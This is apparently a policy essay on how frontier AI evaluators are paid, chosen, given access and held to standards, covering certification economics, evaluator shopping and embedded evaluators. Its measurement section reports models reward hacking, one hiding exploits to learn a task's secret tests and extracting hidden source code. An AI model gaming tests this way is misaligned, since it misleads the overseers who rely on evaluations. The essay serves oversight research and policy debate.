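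The threat of losing business looks like a weak check on evaluators of frontier AI. The worst harms are rare, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. By the time a failure is discovered, the developer may have replaced the model several times, and the evaluator can plausibly say that the flaw arose later or was outside the contract. The evaluator also can't lose more than its own business, however great the harm.

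Barnett argues that some aspects of a certifier's quality become apparent only long after the work is done, and others never do. If an audited company turns out to have irregular accounts, the auditor may have been careless or may have faced a clever fraud, and if nothing turns up, the auditor may have been diligent or lucky. When users cannot tell strict certifiers from lax ones, the certification business itself suffers from adverse selection. Lax certifiers can issue similar-looking reports with less effort, which gives strict ones less reason to stay strict, so the certifiers themselves need to be certified.

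Barnett finds the best evidence for certification in markets for collectibles such as stamps and baseball cards, where certification seems to track price and quality. It probably helps that a second expert can examine the same card.

Barnett doubts that competition makes evaluators more careful. Newcomers need years to earn trust, and users who switch have to learn what an unfamiliar certificate means. Managers also prefer a famous name because it protects them from blame. An established certifier can therefore check less thoroughly, up to the point where its users would rather risk switching. Having many small certifiers is no better, in his view, because it confuses users and lowers V by eroding the profits that give each certifier something to protect.

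Barnett observes that most leading certifiers of consumer and industrial goods are non-profits or take other forms that limit how much insiders can profit, and that these forms appear to be associated with fewer failures. METR and several other AI evaluators may have this advantage. They are non-profits, so they have less to gain financially from a lenient report, though they may still hope for access to the next model.

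### How much a certifier reveals

An honest certifier may still tell buyers very little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Alessandro Lizzeri (1999) modelled what a profit-maximising certifier would choose to publish. In one class of markets, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

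A simplified case shows why. Suppose that models' values to buyers are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and that each developer knows the value of its own model. The certifier sells a "tested" mark for just under $50 and publishes no scores. Buyers assume that any model without the mark is worthless and pay nothing for it. They pay $50, the average value, for a model with the mark. Every developer therefore buys the mark, and the certifier collects nearly $50 from each, although buyers have learned nothing about which models are better.

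If the certifier published exact scores instead, its most profitable fee would be $25. Only developers in the top half would pay it, because the rest would earn more by selling without a score for $25, the average value of models in the bottom half. The certifier would collect an average of $12.50 per developer, a quarter of what it gets for the uninformative mark. The minimum standard would apply if some models were so dangerous that buyers would pay to avoid them. The certifier would refuse those models, because they would lower the value of the mark for everyone else.

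A competitor that published exact scores could break this arrangement. The developer of a $100 model would switch, since the mark earns it only $50, and others near the top would follow. The average quality of the models still carrying the mark would fall, so the next-best developers would leave too. Lizzeri shows that competition can lead evaluators to reveal quality fully, which is the best theoretical support for the market argument.

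The argument assumes that certifiers measure quality accurately and report it truthfully, and that enough of them compete. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that 68% were internal. There were few visible outside evaluators, and the same ones recurred across developers.

Coarse marks are common in practice. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-safety organisation, issue pass-or-fail labels and typically keep the exact test results confidential. The US government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the government's mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the actual energy use and expected cost. Energy Star is not run for profit, so Lizzeri's explanation cannot cover every case.

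His model also treats quality as fixed, whereas a developer can work to make a system safer. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) notes that certifiers then have to reveal information to give producers a reason to improve quality. If every paying developer gets the same mark, none gains by taking more care. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that even a single certifier gives sellers more incentive to provide quality than they would have without one, but that quality stays below the level fully informed buyers would get.

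### What a bad finding costs

Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for signs that developers act on bad findings. Harvard's Belfer Center published their study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in November 2026. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

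They classified 211 of these as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own public safety frameworks. Evaluators can evidently find dangers. The researchers then examined 179 findings that met predefined criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

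Their strict definition of a response required the company to make a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and to publicly document the change and explicitly attribute it to the evaluator's report. Suppose an evaluator reports a prompt that gets a model to write attack code. Blocking the prompt counts as a response if the company announces that it did so because of the report, but not if it blocks the prompt silently or only mentions "improved robustness" in its next release notes.

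Companies may have fixed many of the dangers without saying so, and a security team can have good reasons to keep quiet about a fix. The share they left unaddressed could therefore be far lower than 86%.

The figure is more informative about market discipline. Customers cannot reward a fix they never hear of, and a company losing sales over a published finding would normally want to publicize its fix. Companies rarely did so, which suggests that the findings did little harm to their sales, though lawyers' advice against admitting faults could also explain this.

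Governments put little pressure on companies either. The researchers found documented effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently.

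Brundage and colleagues report that developers have also fixed safety issues before release after the UK and US government institutes found them in testing. These cases are good evidence that evaluation can make models safer, but weaker evidence for market discipline, because the developers acted before any customer could have reacted. They may have feared a later scandal or simply wanted a better product.

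A developer may also do nothing in response to a bad finding. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which publicly assesses developers' safety practices, concluded that their safety frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. Five leading companies did publish and update fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law may have influenced them more than customers did.

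Courts can penalise false safety claims even when customers do not. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia announced consumer-protection lawsuits against SpaceX, X Corp. and the former xAI companies behind the chatbot Grok. The states allege that the companies told users their safeguards worked while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented (Robinson 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). A non-profit had estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, though it did not assess consent. The allegations have not been proved. If suits like these succeed, careless developers will risk penalties for making the same safety claims as careful ones, which would reduce adverse selection without relying on customers.

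### The burden of proof

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction think that evaluations do more harm than good. They start from evaluators' own accounts of how the work is supposed to help, such as a plan published by Apollo Research, which assumes that regulations will demand outside audits and require action after worrying results. The critics answer that no such regulations exist, so a developer can release its model whatever the evaluator finds. They add that evaluation uses money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for binding rules.

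Their deeper complaint is that voluntary evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. If experts seriously disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, the critics argue, its developers should have to show that it won't before they continue. Under voluntary evaluation, developers carry on until an outsider demonstrates a danger. Evaluators cannot demonstrate safety, and the UK institute states that it does not aim to designate any system as safe, but the public may still feel reassured when evaluators raise no alarm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* raises a milder version of this worry, that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

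Defenders of evaluation reply that some rules already exist. California and New York have passed frontier AI laws, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for outside evaluation of systemic risks. They argue that legislators will struggle to require a test that nobody knows how to run. Evaluators' findings also make it easier to persuade legislators that new regulation is necessary.

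The history of drug regulation gives some support to both sides. The United States eventually required manufacturers to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it, and the critics want a similar burden of proof for AI developers. But as Brundage and colleagues recount, pre-market approval became mandatory only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and requirements to prove that drugs worked followed the thalidomide tragedy. If AI regulators had working tests, they might act before people die.

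The critics' claim that no rules exist is out of date, but the rules seem to have seldom had much force, since there has been only one binding action in more than three years of findings. Their complaint about the burden of proof is fair for voluntary evaluation, where a developer can release a model while the evidence is still missing or unclear. It is not a good objection to testing in general, because the same break-in test would put the burden on the developer if the law prohibited release until the model had passed. The law would then need to specify a pass mark.

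## Independence: who pays, who chooses and who grants access

Even if a law set a pass mark, a developer with enough influence over whoever ran the test might still get the result it wanted. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer for access, permission to publish or its staff's next jobs. People tend to judge an evaluator's independence by who pays it, which misses these other forms of dependence.

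### The parts of independence

The most familiar threat to independence is financial. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator that would work inside the company, attacking its newest models and testing their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It therefore risks losing far more than an evaluation fee if it offends Anthropic, although as a large customer it also has its own reasons to want to know whether Claude is safe. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

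Developers also choose their evaluators, and sometimes the individual team members and the questions they examine. Transluce took no payment for a six-week pilot at OpenAI beyond free computing power, equipment and desks. But as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains, each team member needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to screen outsiders who will handle its secrets, but screening would also let it reject someone whose past findings were unwelcome. OpenAI has also published four areas that it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), gives the company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them.

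An evaluator that takes no fee and doesn't report to the developer's managers can still run out of time. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, so by the usual test it is about as independent as an evaluator can be, but it had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research also had less than a week.

Control over publication can matter more than who pays, who chooses or who grants access. METR had deep access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had been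 made and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this kind of trust stops standards from developing. The field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and researchers can hardly develop such methods from judgements whose reasons they cannot see.

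Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people. For example, an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. A tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be gentle with it, and one who has just left a developer may be judging friends' work, or her own. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a protocol for its pilots that covers cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. Long cooling-off periods would keep some of the field's few qualified people idle.

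Finally, an evaluator needs political standing. If officials regard it as partisan, it will have little influence on policy, however careful its work. Some White House officials already think the best-known evaluators are too close to the companies they examine.

### Shopping for a low score

Evaluator shopping means choosing the evaluator whose result is most favourable, or hiring several and publishing only the best result. It can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest.

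The numbers in this example are invented. Five evaluators score the same model on how much it would help someone break into computer networks, and a higher score means more risk. The true score is 5. Each evaluator's result differs from 5 partly by chance, such as how the model's attempts happened to turn out, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It also differs because of the evaluator's method. An evaluator that sets harder tasks or allows fewer attempts will tend to give every model a lower score. The offsets from method average zero across evaluators, with a standard deviation of 1.

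The two sources of error are independent, so their combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12. The lowest of five random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the mean. A developer that commissions all five and publishes the lowest score will therefore understate the risk by about 1.163 × 1.12 = 1.30 points on average, so the public sees a score of about 3.7 instead of 5.

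If all five used the same method, they would have the same offset and their scores would differ only by chance. The lowest score would then be too low by 1.163 × 0.5, or about 0.58 points.

The effect on whether a model passes is larger than these averages suggest. Suppose a model must score 4 or less to pass, so this model should fail. If evaluators use their own methods, a single evaluator would wrongly pass it about 19% of the time, but a developer that could pick the best of five results would get a pass about 64% of the time. With a shared method, those chances fall to about 2% and 11%. A standard therefore makes shopping much less rewarding but doesn't end it, and a developer that paid for ten evaluations would have a better chance than one that paid for five.

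A public register of all engagements would make selective publication visible. If the register listed five engagements and the developer had published one report, readers would ask about the other four. If the developer had to publish all five, the average of their results would have a standard error of only 0.5, even without a shared method. Epoch AI, a research group that builds and runs AI tests, already lists its own engagements, including several for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though it may leave out those under $30,000. A voluntary list like this is useful, but a developer that wanted to hide a bad result would hire evaluators that don't keep one.

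A register also can't show whether a developer chose an evaluator for its leniency. Offsets persist from one job to the next, so a developer can learn from past reports which evaluator is lenient. Choosing the one with the lowest offset of the five would understate the risk by about 1.16 points on average, nearly as much as commissioning all five, and the register would show one engagement and one published report. Only a shared method prevents this, but if that method is too lenient, every evaluator will understate the risk by the same amount and comparing them won't reveal it.

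Economists worked out much of this for credit ratings, after agencies had given top marks to mortgage securities that later collapsed. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that agencies are honest and that investors don't allow for the ratings they never see. Agencies rate a simple bond nearly the same, so its issuer gains little by shopping for the best rating. As assets become more complex, ratings spread out and issuers have more reason to publish only the highest. Adding agencies makes the upward bias in published ratings worse. Frontier models are complex in the same sense, because evaluators' methods can produce very different scores for one model.

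*The Credit Ratings Game* (Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, 2012) also allows rating agencies to cheat. In its model, agencies inflate ratings more when many investors take ratings at face value and when a failure would do little harm to the agency's reputation. Competition can make the market less efficient because issuers can turn to another agency. This conflicts with Lizzeri's finding that competition can lead certifiers to reveal quality fully, largely because Lizzeri's buyers draw the right conclusion from a missing report and some of the investors in *The Credit Ratings Game* do not. Ordinary users of AI products seem more likely to resemble those trusting investors.

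Bolton and his co-authors proposed that issuers should pay before they learn the rating, that agencies should disclose every rating they produce, and that regulators should oversee the methods. Disclosure corresponds roughly to a register, and oversight to a standard. Paying first matters because a client who can see a preliminary result for free can leave before there is any engagement to register.

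### Who funds the outside evaluators

A developer can shop among five evaluators only if five exist, and for some frontier risks there may be fewer. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, covers 519 evaluations from 75 system cards. Developers did 68% of these themselves, leaving about 166 by outsiders, or just over two per system card. The paper also traces the evaluators' funding.

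Some of these outside evaluators receive money from the developers they help to evaluate. The rest of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. Two evaluators with the same funder can both be right, but their agreement is slightly weaker evidence because they may have won their grants by sharing the funder's ideas about which risks matter and how to study them. If one foundation changed its plans, several evaluators could also close at once. The map includes only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so the true ties could be closer.

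For now, developers probably gain more from setting the terms of an evaluation than from making evaluators compete with one another. This could change quickly if the White House accord draws more evaluators into the market, giving developers more choice.

### How much an evaluator may see

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to define it by separating access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and then sets out three levels of access.

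| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black box" | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates; models with low systemic risk |
| AL2, "grey box" | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each word | Substantial | Models with significantly greater capabilities |
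| AL3, "white box" | See everything inside the model and retrain it | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability; release decisions that depend on the result |

(These levels describe what a developer allows, while the AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence the finished audit deserves.)

Deeper access mainly helps evaluators avoid missing a dangerous ability. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing a particular piece of attack code. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers might need thousands of attempts to discover this, but one who sees the output probabilities can calculate the chance directly. An evaluator who can retrain the model can also train it not to refuse, then measure what it can do.

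Developers have reasonable worries about granting this access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and other design secrets. An evaluator's staff could misuse a version of the model without safeguards, or unintentionally carry ideas from one developer to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and records of who opened which file.

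Access is the easiest part of independence to overlook, because a respected evaluator can write an honest report based on only four days of AL1 access. A developer that expects bad findings does not need to find a lenient evaluator if it can give a strict one very little access.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted the industry to slow improvements in AI capabilities and thought that companies would need a way to verify one another's promises. Each developer would give a team such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the company's training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately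 and called on governments to require it of other developers.

There is a strong case for embedding evaluators in AI companies, even apart from the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Testing the finished product would not show, for example, whether anyone reads the monitor's output.

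Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison leaves out that a bank cannot remove its supervisor, who works for an authority that can punish the bank. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, called the access permanent, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, observes that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. He also thinks METR has too few staff for the job.

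Under Amodei's terms, the evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Two people Krywko interviewed for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* were unimpressed. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thought the first proposal had already failed by reserving a right to redact. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

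Chiodo also warned that auditors who get a badge and a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks can then find it hard to criticise them. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people above all, since even a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. So the contact that makes embedded evaluators well informed also threatens their judgement. Rotating the evaluators would help, but each new one would have to learn the company from scratch.

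On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set five conditions in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The table compares them with the published terms of Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, which Transluce described with unusual frankness.

| Condition in the letter | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
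|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on findings | No payment; editorial control, subject to redactions; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to report disagreements | Three other organisations have pilots on related topics |
| Open methods, findings and terms; redaction only for a limited time and to protect a few critical interests; direct contact with the board | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models; a board committee gets the full report |
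| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | A right of appeal to executives and the board committee |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees doing similar work | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |

Accenture would fail the first condition, since it does a lot of other business with Anthropic. Several of the signatories run or work for evaluators that could compete with Accenture for evaluation work, so they gain from a rule that excludes it. The rule is still sensible, and Anthropic has since adopted something similar. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, though the same announcement lists Accenture as an evaluator.

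OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. The pilots the company announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce offer less, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

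Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's control and whether anyone would notice. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition, which limits what Apollo may publish. If an engineer told Apollo that somebody had switched off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from a log. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

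It may need that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers had warned that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Goodfire, by contrast, analyses the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work and welcomes it as such. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but readers should not count the four "embedded assessors" as four independent checks.

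OpenAI replied to its critics that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships and help establish best practices, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It is right about the lack of standards, but that lack can help a developer, because critics can hold OpenAI only to Altman's promise.

Despite the warnings about capture, embedded evaluators have publicly disagreed with a host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. The criticism is mild, and one case can't show what METR would do with a finding that threatened a launch. Still, a captured evaluator probably wouldn't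 have published this disagreement.

### The charge of political closeness

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties to the companies they would police and to effective altruism. This movement tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. For example, one of the lead outside investigators in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

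METR answers that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that former employees of frontier developers are well qualified to test models. These answers are reasonable but incomplete. The timing of Christiano's appointment addresses concerns about that investigation, but not about any later work on OpenAI. Refusing developers' money doesn't remove personal relationships, and METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

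Some critics accuse evaluators both of fearing an AI catastrophe and of being friends with the people who built the models. The fear may lead an evaluator to read ambiguous evidence as alarming, while the friendship may lead them to read it as reassuring. These biases won't necessarily cancel out, and critics who make both charges should say whether they think the reports overstate or understate the risk.

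Replacing these evaluators would not remove the problem, because the alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Defence contractors such as Booz Allen evaluate AI for clients whose business they want to keep. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models, but competitors have a reason to find fault with each other's work. Publishing the test procedure would help more, because sceptics could then repeat the test themselves, whatever they think of the tester's personal ties or views.

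### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues say that the field should urgently explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Developers could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and the fund's managers would hire the evaluators. If six companies contributed equally and one left over a finding, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, whereas an evaluator that relied on that company alone would lose everything. But the companies might all prefer cheap tests and generous deadlines, and if they appoint the managers, they can probably get both. A voluntary fund also gives each company a reason to let the others pay. A compulsory levy under public control would solve both problems, but it would need a law.

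Under a second arrangement, the developer would still pay, but a third party would choose the evaluator. Developers could then no longer shop around for an evaluator, at least for the official result. This works best where many evaluators can do the same job, as in the field experiment in Gujarat, India, that assigned pollution auditors to factories at random. For a test of whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, there may be only two or three competent teams, and a random draw could pick a team that specialises in something else. Evaluators would also have a new incentive to please whoever assigns the work.

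Many people support public funding for AI evaluation. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that testing infrastructure for frontier AI is a public good, like a national standards laboratory, and that the law should insulate it from the companies whose systems it measures. Governments can develop tests themselves, work with contractors, or support outside organisations through grants, as *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* explains. But a government that wants its national AI companies to win may not welcome evidence that their models are dangerous, and ministers can cut an evaluator's budget as easily as a client can cancel a contract. Public salaries are also a problem, because people who can do this work could earn much more from the companies they would be testing.

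Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent work so far. Donors can act quickly and fund research that no customer would buy, but evaluators then depend on a few donors' views about which risks deserve attention. Where those donors have links to effective altruism, their money strengthens the charge that the work is political. A donor may also own shares in a developer, and evaluators should disclose those holdings along with the grant.

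Changing who pays evaluators would not by itself give them access to models. OpenAI pays Transluce no fee but still decides which of its models Transluce may see.

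## The argument that whoever sets the standard decides the result

Suppose an evaluator had escaped every form of dependence on the developer. A public fund pays her, a lottery gave her the job, and she can see whatever an employee can see and publish what she likes. Her verdict would still depend on decisions that she may not have made, such as what to test for and what score is good enough. People who distrust the market for evaluators build their main argument on this:

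1. A verdict on a model depends on what the evaluator measures, how she measures it and where the pass mark lies.
2. Reasonable people make these choices differently, and the differences are large enough to turn a pass into a fail.
3. At present, parties with an interest in the result make the choices.
4. So even an honest and independent evaluator delivers a result that others have shaped.

A verdict obviously depends on such choices. In the earlier example of fifty break-in tasks, which used invented numbers, one model scored from 6% to 89% depending on how the evaluator counted its attempts. The argument needs evidence that the choices matter this much for real models.

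### One model on both sides of a pass mark

The best evidence comes from the time horizon, which METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt METR's tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish in a few minutes.

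If t is the length of a task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has roughly this form, where k determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recounts this as an example of good practice.

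A hypothetical law could bar the release of any model with a horizon of more than eight hours until its developer adds stronger safeguards. GPT-5.4 would fail with a reading of 13 hours and pass with a reading of 6 hours, although the model, the tasks and the runs are the same. The two readings are not very far apart. If k is 1, the model's chance of completing an eight-hour task is 62% on the higher reading and 43% on the lower one.

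The law's drafters would also have to choose how reliable a model must be before its ability counts. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a law that specified 80% would pass GPT-5.4 under either counting rule.

| Reliability written into the law | All successes count | Reward hacking excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 hours: fails | 6 hours: passes |
| 80% (assuming k = 1) | About 3.3 hours: passes | 1.5 hours: passes |

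METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible if the aim is to find out whether a model can do a programmer's work. This is less clearly right if the worry is network intrusion, because cheating can show some of the skill an intruder needs. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer.

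METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how cheating was counted. It was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with the cheating attempts discarded, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. All three estimates are above eight hours, so the imaginary law would have caught this model under any of these rules. But the 95% confidence interval around the lowest estimate ran from 5 to 40 hours, so even people who agreed on the rule could have disagreed about whether the model had failed. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

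### How long to let a model try

An evaluator also has to decide when to stop a model that has not yet succeeded, usually by setting a token budget. According to OpenAI's playbook, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in the UK institute's simulated network attacks improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

A larger token budget can also move a model across the eight-hour mark. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated 80% time horizons on a separate set of cybersecurity tasks. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. One of AISI's simulations, a 32-step attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run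 at 10 million could have truthfully reported that no model completed the attack.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains why there may be no correct compute budget for an evaluation. High budgets are informative about what well-resourced attackers could achieve, and low budgets about what people with less money could. An evaluator who picks a budget is therefore also picking an attacker, and it is not a technical question whether the public should worry more about a foreign intelligence service or a teenager.

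Even AISI has knowingly used too low a budget, capping each task at 2.5 million tokens in its long-running measurements of cyber capability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The cap keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. That is acceptable for tracking progress, but not for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

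The effect of the token budget varies with the test. McFadyen and colleagues, who work mainly at AISI, compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the models stopped improving within the usual budget. More tokens helped most where a model can check its own work by, for example, running code or testing an exploit, as it can in network intrusion.

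Choices about counting and budgets reverse a verdict only when the pass mark lies between the results they produce. If one method gives a model a horizon of ten minutes and another gives it thirty, the model stays under an eight-hour limit either way. An evaluator therefore cannot get any result she likes. But developers and governments most want a reliable answer when a model is close to a threshold, and they seldom need help with models that are far from one.

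### Who sets the thresholds

Developers currently set the pass marks in their safety frameworks, which are company policies on which dangerous capabilities to look for, how much capability calls for stronger safeguards, and who decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

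Many of these thresholds are vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, often because its threshold relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". None of the twelve committed to letting outside evaluators report without suppression. The researchers work for SaferAI and took their criteria from an earlier proposal that one of them co-wrote, so their scores also depend on who set the standard. But readers can check the scores, because the study gives a quotation and a reason for each.

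Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic is the easiest company to track because it publishes a list of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table gives the main changes since the start of 2025.

| Date | What changed | Reason that Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Split its threshold for automated AI research in two; added one for help with state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than its existing safeguards |
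| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated and state-compromised insiders from the attackers its security standard must stop | The dangers in question mostly don't depend on stolen model weights |
| February 2026 | Separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer promises to follow alone | If careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace |
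| April 2026 | Reworded the threshold for automated AI research | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely |
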